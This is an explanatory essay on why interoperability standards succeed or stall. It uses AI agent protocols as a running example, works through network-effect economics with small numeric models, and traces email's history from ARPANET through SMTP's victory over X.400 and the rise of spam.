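# Interoperability standards from email to AI agent protocols: what makes a standard succeed

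## What is an interoperability standard, and what counts as success?

An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets systems from different makers work together without custom work for each pair. Email users, for example, can write to people at other providers because the providers' servers follow the same rules for passing messages on. The web, the telephone network and payment cards use similar standards. Some standards spread to nearly every connected machine, while others disappeared despite support from governments and large companies. Since late 2024, companies have been proposing new standards for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions in other systems.

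Consider one such task. A customer has ordered a jacket in the wrong size and asks her AI agent to change the order before the parcel leaves. The agent comes from one company, the shop's order system from another, and the engineers of the two have never spoken. The request will go through only if both systems follow the same conventions on six points:

- The address. The agent has to reach the machine at the shop that accepts order changes, which is probably not the one behind the shop's home page.
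- The message format. One system may expect the order number in a field called "order_id" while the other sends "orderNumber". Either is fine, so long as both use it.
- The meaning. "Change" could mean amending the existing order, or cancelling it and placing a new one. If the jacket was on sale last week, the difference is money.
- Identity. The shop needs evidence of which customer the agent acts for, and perhaps of which company runs the agent.
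- Permission. The customer may have allowed the agent to look at her orders and swap a size, but not to spend more.
- Errors. The parcel may already have gone, and the agent needs to learn that. Worse, the connection may drop just after the request arrives, and then the agent needs a safe way to ask again without buying a second jacket.

A person on the shop's website settles all of this by reading the page. An agent can try to do the same by clicking through pages meant for people, but it has to infer the answers again at every shop. A protocol, which is a set of rules for the messages two machines exchange, fixes the answers in advance.

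### Counting the connections

Suppose ten agents and 1,000 businesses want to deal with one another but have no shared protocol. Each agent-business pair needs its own connection, so developers have to write 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 pieces of custom software and repair each one whenever either side changes its system. If everyone follows one protocol, each party implements it once, and the total falls to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. In general, *m* agents and *n* businesses need *m* × *n* connections without a protocol and *m* + *n* implementations with one. Adding an eleventh agent requires 1,000 more connections without a protocol but only one more implementation with one.

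This arithmetic slightly overstates the savings from a standard. It treats every piece of work as the same size, but a general protocol can take longer to implement than a single custom link because it includes options that a given business never needs. The savings also depend on having many parties on both sides. One agent and 1,000 businesses need 1,000 connections without a standard and 1,001 implementations with one, so a company that is alone on its side of the market saves no work by sharing a protocol.

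The count also does not show that there must be exactly one protocol. If all 1,010 parties support two rival protocols, they write 2,020 implementations, still about a fifth of 10,000. With many rivals, though, most of the savings disappear. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (Sharma, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) compared eight agent protocols and related formats and found that none worked with the others. A company whose agents must deal with several of these systems has to commit to one protocol or rebuild its agents for each.

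### Specifications, layers and gateways

A protocol becomes a standard when many independent parties follow its published specification, whether an official body approved it or it became common through use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's core protocols, uses the word more narrowly, for specifications it has agreed on. Under either definition, following a standard is normally voluntary. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) says that a standard amounts to "this is the description of how to do it", and that the IETF does not try to mandate or police its use. A company can ignore a standard, but it then cannot exchange messages with those that follow it.

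A specification is a document, and an implementation is working software that follows it. Two teams can read the same sentence in a specification differently. If one team writes the software for both ends, it fills gaps in the text with its own assumptions, and the gaps stay hidden. For this reason, the IETF reserves its highest grade for specifications with at least two independent implementations that work together. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a June 2026 draft revision of the IETF's procedures, keeps this rule. According to *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a common complaint about the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP), an early attempt to bring web services to mobile phones, was that its specification left too much open, so different makers' products had trouble working together.

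No single protocol covers all six points in the jacket example. Engineers stack protocols in layers, each of which relies on the one below. When the agent sends its request, the Internet Protocol (IP) carries small packets of data from one numbered address to another. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), one layer up, puts the packets in order and resends any that go missing. HTTP, the protocol of the web, turns the resulting stream into a request and a reply. Any rules the agent and the shop share about orders sit on top of HTTP, and the meaning of "change" matters only at that level. A new protocol at the top can use everything underneath, so people can try a new way of exchanging jackets without replacing any routers. Sharma and colleagues' main design advice for agent protocols is to take advantage of this by staying as close as possible to existing web technology.

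The client is the side that starts the exchange, and the server is the side that waits for requests and answers them. These are roles, not types of machine. The shop's order system is a server when the agent contacts it and a client when it then contacts the warehouse.

Email also uses federation, in which separately run servers exchange messages and together provide what feels like one service. The sender's program passes a message to the sender's mail server, which passes it to the recipient's mail server, which may belong to a different company. Messaging apps are mostly not federated. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues described iMessage, WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram as largely incompatible, each with its own protocols, message format and system of identities. Federation lets users choose and change their provider, but it does not by itself keep the market open. Nottingham, in *Centralization,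 Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, points out that fighting spam has made running one's own mail server so much work that many people use a large provider instead.

A gateway can translate between two systems that follow different standards. WAP phones reached the web through a gateway that the phone company ran, and adding a new site often required the company's help. Sharma and colleagues note that gateways break when either protocol changes and give attackers an extra target, as thefts from the "bridges" between blockchains have shown. The number of translations to maintain also grows quickly, since eight incompatible protocols form 28 pairs and each pair needs its own.

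### Who makes standards

A specification becomes a *de jure* standard when an official body approves it, and a *de facto* standard when so many people use it that it becomes the norm without such approval. The IETF's rules for outside work allow for both. Salz and Bradner list the products of national and international bodies in one category and, in another, proprietary specifications so widely used that the internet community may treat them as standards.

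Official bodies differ a good deal in who makes decisions and in what they require before approving a standard. The IETF has no members, so anyone can take part by joining a mailing list, and it counts over 7,000 active participants a year. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. In the IETF's guide to working groups, this means agreement among a very large majority of those who care, after the minority's objections have been heard and addressed. A specification first becomes a Proposed Standard, usually without needing working software. After at least six months, it can become an Internet Standard if it has two independent implementations, wide deployment and a record of successful operation, though not every specification advances that far.

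The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops web technologies such as the styling language CSS. Its specifications move from Working Draft to Candidate Recommendation to Recommendation, after W3C (2025) removed a stage between the last two. The consortium endorses only Recommendations as standards, and asks that they have adequate implementation experience and a public test suite. Yet according to W3C's *Considerations on the final maturity stage of group deliverables*, some groups choose to stop at Candidate Recommendation because that stage can fit better with how implementers work. Their specifications may be in daily use in browsers without the consortium's formal endorsement, which blurs the line between official standards and standards by use.

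The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, which vote on its standards. ISO describes six stages, from a proposal through working and committee drafts to publication. To pass the two final ballots, a text needs the support of two thirds of the countries that participate in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. ISO, unlike the IETF, lists no test of working software among its stages, so a committee can finish a standard before anyone has tried to build it.

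The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes Recommendations, mostly for telephone and data networks. Groups of experts write the text, and governments and member companies then have four weeks to comment. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the text is approved. According to ITU's *Standards approval*, this fast route, which dates from 2001, takes two months on average, compared with around four years until the mid-1990s. These figures cover only approval and publication, not the years that experts may spend on the draft. Governments keep the final decision where a Recommendation has regulatory implications. Campos (2022) reminds committee chairs that Recommendations are not binding and depend on others being willing to adopt them.

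Companies can also develop standards without these bodies. Some form an industry consortium with its own entry rules. The consortium behind WAP charged US$27,000 to join, and using the protocol required paying royalties on two patents. Others write a specification alone, as the network company Novell did with IPX, a rival to IP in the 1980s and 1990s, and as Anthropic and Google each did with the first versions of their agent protocols.

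A protocol can succeed before a standards body approves it. HTTP's early growth took place outside the IETF, which standardised and refined the protocol later. Thaler and Aboba found the same order of events in many of their cases, with the IETF stepping in only once success was certain. An IETF working group may still take over an outside specification today if the original developer hands over control of future changes, and a W3C Recommendation can likewise become an ISO standard. A protocol's origin in a single company is therefore weak evidence of what it will become.

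### Success and failure

The most useful definition comes from Thaler and Aboba, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, who call a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed. Wide deployment need not mean use between organisations. They count DHCP, which assigns addresses to devices within a single network, as a success alongside SMTP, which carries email between organisations.

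They then picture each protocol's design as a box with two dimensions, purpose and scale. A protocol is successful if it fills its box, and "wildly successful" if it far outgrows the box in one or both dimensions. HTTP outgrew both. Its designers meant it for web pages, but programmers also used it for exchanges between programs and for getting traffic through firewalls. IPv4, the version of IP on which the internet grew up, could hardly outgrow its purpose, since its designers meant it to carry everything. But it did outgrow its scale, and the shortage of addresses became a problem only after the network had far exceeded the original plans.

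Wild success creates problems. Design decisions that suited a protocol's original purpose can cause trouble when it is used for another, implementers add workarounds without understanding the whole design, and popularity attracts attackers. Thaler and Aboba warn of "death by success", where a protocol collapses under attacks or its own growth.

Their definition is looser than it looks. They call WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, successful because it spread widely, although its purpose was privacy and its cryptography was faulty. In practice, they seem to judge success mostly by deployment and very little by quality. They also conclude that, in the cases they studied, meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters contributed more to success than good design. A protocol that is successful in this sense is widely used, but it may not be safe or fair to those who depend on it.

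A failing protocol can show one of three signs. It may have no mainstream implementations. It may be implemented but not deployed, as when devices ship with a feature that everyone leaves switched off. Or it may be deployed but have no application that uses it. Thaler and Aboba regard these as symptoms, usually of costs that outweigh the benefits for somebody who would have to act. The distinction matters for judging new protocols because companies like to announce the early stages of adoption. A long list of firms that support a specification is at best evidence of implementation, and it shows little about how many customers have used the specification to change an order.

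Every protocol shows all three signs of failure on the day it is published. Thaler and Aboba therefore suggest waiting 5 to 10 years before declaring an average protocol a failure. That figure is the 2008 judgement of two experienced engineers, not a measurement, and it applies only to failure, since a protocol can succeed much sooner. Under the 5-year minimum, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, could not be judged a failure before late 2029.

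## Why do some standards spread while others stall?

Every new protocol starts with almost no users, which can itself keep others away. Economists explain this through network effects, in which a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Some network effects are direct. For example, a telephone is more useful when there are more people to call. Others are indirect. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, one of the field's founding papers, Katz and Shapiro (1985) give the example of personal computers, whose buyers care how many other people own similar machines because more owners attract more software.

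Network effects cause two problems, which Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) treats separately. First, each new adopter benefits the existing ones but has no reason to count that benefit when deciding, so too few may join. Second, each new adopter strengthens everyone else's reason to adopt, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Even a standard that every firm wants can stall if they expect each other not to adopt it.

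### Ten firms and a protocol

Suppose ten identical firms are each deciding whether to adopt a protocol. Adoption costs a firm 5, and the firm gains 1 for each other firm that adopts. A firm that doesn't adopt pays and gains nothing.

A firm that adopts alone has nobody to exchange messages with and loses 5. If all ten firms adopt, each has nine partners and gains 4, for a total of 40. "Nobody adopts" and "everybody adopts" are both stable, because no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. The firms can therefore remain stuck with no adoption even though all ten prefer full adoption.

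The critical mass lies between the two. It is the number of adopters at which every remaining firm gains by joining, which here is six. With five adopters, the next firm only breaks even, but with six it gains 1, and each later firm gains more.

Now suppose the protocol also gives each adopter a benefit of 6 regardless of whether others adopt, perhaps because the software organizes the firm's own order records. The first adopter now gains 1, so "nobody adopts" is no longer a stable outcome.

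| Other firms that adopt | Net gain from adopting | Net gain with the extra benefit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 10 |

A smaller stand-alone benefit of 3 also helps. A lone adopter still loses 2, but the critical mass falls from six to three. Protocol engineers call a protocol incrementally deployable if early adopters gain something before most others adopt it.

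Farrell and Klemperer cite case studies in which home video recorders first caught on because buyers valued them for recording television programmes, even with no films to rent. RCA and CBS sold machines that could only play pre-recorded material, and those failed, partly because they couldn't record television.

### Expectations and the order of moves

Without the stand-alone benefit, the ten firms' expectations of one another, rather than the protocol itself, determine which of the two outcomes they reach. Expectations are also central to Katz and Shapiro's model, in which a few firms sell similar products in a market that lasts one period. Customers differ in how much they would pay for the product itself, but all place the same value on the size of its network. They must guess each network's size before buying, and the model includes only outcomes in which they guess correctly.

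Katz and Shapiro prove that if all the products work together, only one outcome is possible in their model, and the firms share the market equally. If the products are incompatible, several outcomes are possible, and one firm may take the whole market because customers expect it to, even though its product is no better than the others. This can happen when *v*(*A*) ≥ *A*, where *A* is the most that any customer would pay for the product without a network, beyond the cost of making it, and *v*(*A*) is the value to a customer of belonging to a network of *A* people. The condition is easier to meet when network effects are strong or the product has little use by itself. Katz and Shapiro suggest that IBM's reputation as a market leader may explain its quick rise in personal computers.

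Expectations are less of an obstacle when firms choose one after another in public. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that adoption need not stall if every firm prefers universal adoption and knows that the others do too. If nine of the ten firms have adopted, the last gains 4 by joining. Each earlier firm can foresee that the firms after it will follow if it adopts, so the first firm adopts and the rest join. Even if the first three firms refuse, the fourth gains 1 by starting, since the six firms after it will join.

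This result relies on a lot of foresight, and Farrell and Klemperer accept it only "if one trusts long chains of backward induction". It also weakens when firms are unsure of each other's preferences, because a firm that would happily follow may be afraid to adopt first. Rysman, comparing the early models, notes that with imperfect information adoption can fail altogether. One remedy is for firms to negotiate before making choices they cannot reverse, which is how Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, describe the role of standards committees. The alternative is for one firm to commit and hope the rest follow.

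### Paying the first adopters

A sponsor can also pay firms to adopt a standard until it reaches critical mass. Suppose each firm looks only at how many others have already adopted. The first firm then needs 5 to cover its loss, the second 4, the third 3, the fourth 2 and the fifth 1. The sixth breaks even, so a token payment is enough, and the rest gain by joining. The sponsor therefore spends just over 15 to produce gains worth 40.

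The sponsor could spend even less by credibly promising money back, plus a small bonus, to any firm that adopts and does not come out ahead. Each firm is then better off adopting whatever the others do, so all ten adopt and the sponsor pays nothing. Farrell and Klemperer find such contracts promising in theory but rarely used.

Someone has to be willing to sponsor a standard. Margolis and Stan Liebowitz argue that ownership and contracts solve much of the supposed problem. A company that owns a network can lose money on early customers and recover it from later ones, so it has a reason to pay for growth. But Farrell and Klemperer reply that an owner often cannot tell which customers need the subsidy, and subsidizing everyone is expensive. The argument also applies poorly to open standards, because when anyone may implement a specification for free, nobody can recover the early losses. Katz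 and Shapiro similarly note that a firm that cannot profit from the size of its network may not invest in building one.

They also found that an owner can sometimes earn more by letting competitors in. Customers expect a monopolist to charge high prices, so they expect its network to stay small and will pay less for the product.

### Replacing a standard that people already use

Most new protocols compete with an installed base, meaning the equipment, software and users already committed to an existing way of doing things. Suppose the ten firms all use an old standard that gives each of them a benefit of 1 for every other user, or 9 in all. A new standard gives 1.5 for every other user, and switching costs 2. If all ten switch, each ends up with 13.5 − 2 = 11.5, a gain of 2.5. But the first firm to switch has no partners on the new standard and drops from 9 to −2. A firm gains by switching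 only once at least five others have moved.

Economists call it excess inertia when users stay with an old standard although everyone together would be better off with the new one. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) shows how this can happen when users can only move gradually, because the early movers bear most of the disadvantages of being incompatible. It also describes the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which new users may rush to the new standard without considering the loss to those left on the old one, even when the switch does more harm than good. Because switching can be harmful overall, a large installed base does not prove that a market is stuck.

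*Migration Between Platforms* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2017) models gradual migration by giving users chances to switch at random times. The larger the old platform's average share of users during the migration, the greater its advantage. When users have different preferences, some delay switching or never switch.

Companies can use pricing and product announcements to influence which standard spreads. In Farrell and Saloner's 1986 model, a temporary price cut by the established firm can keep a rival out permanently, and announcing a product early can determine whether it succeeds, because some buyers wait for it. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence that the early announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, delayed adoption of the DVD.

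The first mover loses less if it can keep the old standard. If a firm in the example above can run both, it keeps its 9 and loses only the 2 that the new software costs. Many households did this when they bought a DVD player and kept their video recorder. In a similar case, according to Farrell and Klemperer, owners of black-and-white television sets in America could not watch broadcasts in the first colour standard, and the regulator soon adopted a different one that worked with the old sets.

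A gateway between standards has a less certain effect. In the original game, adoption costs 5 and each partner is worth 1. If a free but imperfect gateway lets adopters and non-adopters exchange messages, each such partner might be worth 0.6. The first adopter then reaches nine firms through the gateway and gains 9 × 0.6 − 5 = 0.4. The second is 0.2 better off adopting than relying on the gateway. The third is no better off, so adoption stops at two. The gateway removes the first adopter's loss, but it also removes most of the others' incentive to join. The ten firms together gain 11.2, compared with 0 if none adopt and 40 if all do.

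### Agents on one side, businesses on the other

Agent protocols link agent makers, who want many businesses to accept their agents, with businesses, which want many agents to be able to reach them. Neither group gains much directly from having more members. Payment cards have the same structure, with cardholders on one side and merchants on the other.

Suppose ten companies each make an agent, and 1,000 businesses might deal with those agents. Implementing a protocol costs any party 5. A business gains 1 for each agent that can reach it, and an agent maker gains 0.01 for each business its agent can reach. So a business will wait until six agent makers have adopted the protocol, and an agent maker will wait until more than 500 businesses have. A sponsor could start adoption by paying the costs of 501 businesses, a total of 2,505, or of six agent makers, a total of 30. If it paid the six agent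 makers, all 1,000 businesses would then gain by joining, and the other four agent makers would follow.

With these numbers, it is far cheaper to start on the side with few members. Real agents also differ in size. If one agent has so many users that a business gains 6 from reaching it alone, its maker can start the whole process by adopting. The maker of an agent with few users would find this harder, however good its protocol.

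Competition between businesses also makes it harder to say who benefits. Farrell and Klemperer describe research on payment cards showing that a merchant can have a good reason to accept cards even when merchants as a group gain nothing. Suppose customers would buy the same number of jackets with or without agents. The first shop to accept agents takes sales from the others, which then start accepting them to win those sales back. Once every shop accepts agents, each sells as many jackets as before but has paid for the software. Wide adoption would therefore be poor evidence that a protocol had made businesses better off.

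Cards also show that a market need not settle on one network. Merchants accept several kinds of card and many people carry more than one, a practice economists call multi-homing. If businesses can support two agent protocols cheaply, they have less need to guess which will win.

### Do markets get stuck with inferior standards?

If early events can decide which standard wins, a market might settle on a poor one and stay there, which economists call lock-in. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that the layout became dominant through small historical accidents. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use. In David's view, the industry had standardised too early and on the wrong system, while better layouts such as Dvorak's remained rare.

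Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the QWERTY story in 1990, arguing that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak and mixed, and that any advantage might be only a few percent. If so, a trained typist who stays with QWERTY may be right that retraining is not worth the trouble. They also pointed to vigorous competition among early keyboards, including public typing contests. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which sets out their side, accepts that the past influences the future but objects to the stronger claim that markets remain tied to choices that no longer make sense.

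Farrell and Klemperer separate the question of whether QWERTY won a fair test at the time from whether switching would be worthwhile now. On the first, they note that Liebowitz and Margolis do not directly address whether the market should have allowed for layouts nobody had yet tried. On the second, they consider new typists, who have nothing to unlearn. If typing takes up a fifth of working time and QWERTY is 5% worse, a new typist who still chooses it must value using the common layout at 1% of earnings or more. Sceptics can reject the 5% figure, but they then have to explain why nearly the same layout has suited many languages and a century of changing machines.

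Experiments have not settled whether people get stuck with inferior standards. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a 2009 laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no cases in which participants stayed with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But other experiments cited by Farrell and Klemperer found that people often fail to coordinate on the best option. Laboratory games also leave out the years of training and existing equipment that David's argument depends on. Farrell and Simcoe explain in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) that better evidence is scarce because a proper test would give an early lead at random to one of two clearly unequal standards. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025), Galbraith and Kay blame David's article for cementing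 two misconceptions.

The keyboard is therefore weak evidence that markets choose badly. It suggests that an established standard can hold off a slightly better rival, but not whether it can hold off a much better one. Farrell and Simcoe add that even if markets usually pick the right standard, they may pick it late. Buyers who fear choosing the losing standard wait, as some did while two groups of manufacturers fought over the standard for 56K modems.

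### Who pays and who gains

The ten firms in the first example are identical, but real firms differ. Suppose adoption costs one of them 12 because its systems are old. It would lose 3 even if the other nine adopted, so it stays out, and each of the others gains 3 instead of 4. Its adoption would be worth 9 in total to the others, more than its loss of 3, so they could pay it to join, but somebody would have to organise the payment.

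A firm may also oppose a standard because compatibility helps its competitors. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility and firms with small ones tend to favour it. The large firm already offers its customers a big network, and it loses market share when all firms' customers can reach one another. It can veto a joint standard by refusing to take part, but it can't veto a gateway that a small firm is able to build alone, though it may go to court. Katz and Shapiro point out that patent and copyright law can determine whether a small firm can achieve compatibility alone or needs the large firm's cooperation.

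In their model, an industry-wide standard that raises the firms' combined profits also benefits society, provided the cost of compatibility does not depend on how much they sell. Firms may still reject worthwhile standards, because customers receive part of the benefit. But when only some firms agree on a standard, their incentive to adopt it can be too strong, because they ignore the losses of firms outside the group.

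Even firms that all want a common standard can disagree about which one. Farrell and Simcoe list the usual reasons, including patents, existing products and a head start in building the software. *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988) describes such a disagreement over the Unix operating system. Computer makers broadly wanted a shared version, but when AT&T agreed to develop one with Sun Microsystems, competitors feared that the two would always be ahead. Seven of them announced their own foundation in May 1988, and each sponsor committed $4.5 million a year for three years. By October a second group had formed around AT&T, and two competing standards seemed likely.

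The simple models also treat "the adopter" as a single decision-maker. Farrell and Klemperer note that for computer memory, the choice may lie with memory makers, computer makers or computer buyers. Likewise, a shop's software supplier may bear the cost of a new protocol while the shop and its customers benefit. The models also usually assume that every new adopter is welcome. Farrell and Klemperer mention spammers as an exception, since each one makes the network worse for everybody else. They reasonably expect the overall network effect to survive a few such users, but a network that lets anyone join cannot count on the number staying small.

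## How did email become universal, and what did its openness cost?

Almost anyone can join the email network. Whoever owns a domain name, such as north.example, can run a mail server for it, and any other mail server can then send it messages without a prior agreement. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of close to 300 billion messages a day. Servers exchange these messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982 and originally had no way to verify the sender.

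### How a message travels

Suppose Ada, whose address is ada@north.example, writes to Ben at ben@south.example. Her mail program gives the message to north.example's server, which then works through six steps:

1. It finds the right machine. The server looks up south.example in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names, and reads the domain's MX ("mail exchanger") records. These list the machines that accept mail for the domain, each with a preference number, and the server tries the lowest number first.
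2. It connects. The other machine sends a greeting. Ada's server introduces itself with the command `EHLO north.example`, and the other machine replies with a list of the optional features it supports.
3. It names the sender with `MAIL FROM:<ada@north.example>`. Error reports go to this address.
4. It names the recipient with `RCPT TO:<ben@south.example>`, repeating the command for each further recipient. The other machine answers each one with a number, such as 250 for "accepted" or 550 for "refused".
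5. It sends the command `DATA` and then the text, which begins with the familiar lines for From, To, Date and Subject. A line containing only a full stop marks the end.
6. It waits for a final 250. From then on the receiving server is responsible for the message and must either deliver it or report the failure.

Mail engineers call the addresses in steps 3 and 4 the envelope. As with a paper letter, they need not match the names on the sheet inside. Mailing lists and blind copies depend on this, since the envelope includes recipients who aren't on the To line.

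The MX record also separates an address from the company that handles its mail. For example, the MX record for the University of California, San Diego, points to inbound.ucsd.edu, but Liu and colleagues traced that machine to Proofpoint, a commercial mail-filtering company.

Almost everything the receiving server learns in these steps is an unverified claim by the sender. A criminal can rent a machine, connect to south.example, and give a bank's address in the EHLO command, on the envelope and in the From line. The Date and Subject can also be false. Only the recipient's address and the numeric address of the connecting machine are hard to fake. Without a real recipient address, the message can't be delivered, and without a real numeric address, the machine wouldn't receive the server's replies.

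Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the third version of the specification, admits that "fairly casual users" can fool a naive recipient by entering someone else's address. But he calls attempts to prevent this "largely misguided" because they interfere with honest uses, such as an assistant sending mail for a manager or a company directing replies to a different address. Klensin expected real security to come from digital signatures on the messages themselves, but few people adopted them. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *They Will See Johnny's Message*, cite a measurement in which only 5.46% of users had ever used either of the two main systems for signing and encrypting messages.

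### From many networks to one

Email is older than the internet. *Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022) dates the first email program to 1965, when users could only send messages to others on the same computer. In late 1971 engineers demonstrated mail between computers on the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department, and within months it was in wide use there.

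Nobody had planned this in much detail. Dave Crocker, who later wrote the standard for message headers, recalls in *On the Origins of Internet Mail Species* (1994) that the ARPANET's planners concentrated on moving data and left applications mostly to graduate students, who expected professionals to take over, but none did. The students and their colleagues first sent mail using the protocol for copying files, and agreed on message headers in 1973 and on fuller formats in 1975 and 1977. Feinler and Vittal warn that documents defining such formats often recorded what people had already built and were using.

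By then email was spreading beyond the ARPANET. In 1978 programmers began passing mail between Unix computers over dial-up telephone lines. According to Living Internet's *Email History*, Crocker and colleagues at the University of Delaware built a similar relay for US Army sites that couldn't connect to the ARPANET directly. Two university networks, CSNET and BITNET, followed in 1981. Companies also sold their own systems, including CompuServe from 1979 and MCI Mail from 1983, but customers of one usually could not write to customers of another.

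Jonathan Postel published SMTP in August 1982 as RFC 821, one of the numbered documents in which internet engineers set out their specifications. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) let mail cross several networks by allowing a server to accept a message for someone elsewhere and relay it, provided that it knew the final destination. The underlying network only had to provide a channel that delivered data reliably and in order.

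Relaying made gateways practical, though at first they were awkward to use. The sender often had to write the route into the address. For example, mail to `jan%host.bitnet@gateway.example` went to the gateway, which passed it to Jan's computer on BITNET. MX records, introduced in 1986, removed much of this trouble by letting a site with no internet connection have an ordinary internet address. The site's MX record pointed to a gateway that passed on its mail.

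Commercial services joined one at a time. Feinler and Vittal list a link between internet mail and MCI Mail in August 1984, one between MCI Mail and CompuServe in February 1986, and CompuServe's connection to the internet in July 1989. The internet's operators permitted commercial use in December 1991, and over the next few years the large consumer services made internet mail a standard part of their service.

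In the ten-firm example, a gateway could stall adoption because firms that could already exchange messages had less reason to change. Email gateways seem to have encouraged adoption instead, perhaps because a service with an internet gateway already used SMTP to exchange mail with the internet, whatever its customers used inside. One gateway connected it to every other network that had one, so nobody had to build a separate gateway for each pair. As more networks connected through the internet, an internet address became the one worth giving out.

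### The official rival

For years many experts expected a different email system to win. According to *History of email* on Kris Yotam's wiki, either X.400 or a commercial system seemed likely to dominate in the late 1980s and early 1990s. X.400 was the mail standard of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of network standards developed by ISO and the ITU's telephone committee. Computer makers and telephone companies supported OSI, and several governments told their agencies to buy it.

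X.400 specified far more features than SMTP. Its 1984 version let a sender ask for proof of delivery, mark a message as urgent, delay it until a set time, and include material other than plain text, such as a fax. The 1988 version added encryption and digital signatures. SMTP could carry only plain text in the basic English character set, and its main guarantee was that a server would try to deliver the message and report if it couldn't.

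X.400 addresses were lists of attributes. Ada's address might have been:

`C=GB; ADMD=TELCO; PRMD=NORTH; O=RESEARCH; S=LOVELACE; G=ADA`

C is the country, ADMD the public carrier, PRMD the private organisation's mail system, O the organisation, and S and G the surname and given name. This format suited a directory, where software could search for a person by employer and name, but it was hard to read out over the telephone. The address also included the carrier's name, so in principle an organisation that changed carriers had to change its addresses. Ada's internet address stays the same when the organisation changes mail providers, as long as it keeps the north.example domain, because only the MX record has to change.

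Using X.400 was also expensive. The public carriers, often telephone companies, typically charged for each message. X.400 software had to support several layers of other OSI protocols, and the official documents cost money, while anyone could read the RFCs for free. A widely used version of Unix, released by the University of California, Berkeley in 1983, included a mail server that used SMTP.

SMTP became more popular than X.400, but the two standards appeared only about two years apart. Feinler and Vittal date the first proposal for an international mail standard to September 1978 and the start of drafting to April 1980. The committee adopted X.400 in October 1984, after RFC 821 had defined SMTP in 1982. SMTP was a tidier way to run a service that people had already used for a decade, whereas X.400 still had to attract its own users, and commercial software for it had yet to be developed.

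### How SMTP caught up

SMTP's lack of features mattered less because they could be added without replacing every mail server. In June 1992, MIME (Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions) did this by encoding new material as ordinary text. The sender's program turns a photograph into letters and digits, which makes the file about a third larger, and adds a label identifying it as an image. Mail servers relay it like any other text, and the recipient's program reads the label and turns the text back into a picture.

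Only Ada's and Ben's programs needed to support MIME, so two people could start using it without anyone else's help. If Ben had an old program, he saw gibberish instead of the picture but could still read Ada's note.

Features that did involve the servers used the greeting in step 2. In work that began in 1990, engineers replaced the original greeting, `HELO`, with `EHLO`, which requests a list of the other server's extra features. A new server can use an extra feature when the other one offers it and fall back on the 1982 rules when it doesn't. Crocker writes in *A history of e-mail* that "selective increments" like this kept the working system stable for its users.

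### Did the simple standard beat the complex one?

The usual explanation for SMTP's victory is that it was simple and X.400 was complicated. Sharma and colleagues rely on this account when they argue that agent protocols should be minimal. They contrast OSI's struggles with the "pragmatic success" of TCP/IP and name SMTP as one of the minimal standards that worked. Klensin similarly argues from experience that "protocols with few options tend towards ubiquity" and that those with many tend to be forgotten.

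Simplicity explains part of SMTP's success. A student could write a working SMTP program in a short time, and fewer options leave fewer ways for two programs to be incompatible. But plenty of simple systems lost. MCI Mail and CompuServe were easy to use, and their customers still ended up writing to internet addresses. Neither service had a specification that competitors were free to adopt.

SMTP also had advantages unrelated to its design: the ARPANET's existing users, public money for the network it ran on, and free documents and software. Thaler and Aboba ranked good design low among the causes of success and found that freely available code often mattered more than any technical consideration. SMTP was simpler and cheaper than X.400 and was in use earlier, so we cannot tell from its victory how much each advantage contributed.

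Andrew Russell, in *OSI: The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), describes OSI committees that had to satisfy rival computer makers, telephone monopolies and national governments, which had good commercial reasons to disagree. The internet's designers were a smaller group with military funding and a working network. On this view, OSI was slow and complicated because it tried to include so many interests. Copying SMTP's short specification would not help a protocol whose sponsors have the same disagreements.

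Email has not stayed simple, either. Klensin's 2008 specification runs to more than 90 pages, and it covers neither MIME nor the checks on senders that came later. The complexity came gradually, mostly after people depended on email and had a reason to put up with it. X.400 still survives in places such as military and air traffic messaging, where an authority can require it. It seems fairer to conclude that email won because people could start with little effort or expense and add the hard parts later, and that simplicity was one of several things that made starting easy.

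### The price of an open door

Unwanted mail was one of the hard problems. ARPANET engineers were discussing junk mail by 1975, and the first commercial spam went out on the network in May 1978, four years before SMTP. The network was then small enough that an annoyed administrator could find the sender and complain.

Spam is profitable on an open network even when almost nobody wants it. Suppose that sending a million messages costs $100, and that one recipient in 100,000 buys something that earns the sender $20. The ten sales bring in $200, a profit of $100. If the other recipients each take two seconds to delete the message, they lose more than 550 hours in total, which the sender doesn't pay for. By 2008, Klensin was reporting that many operators received far more unwanted bulk mail than wanted mail.

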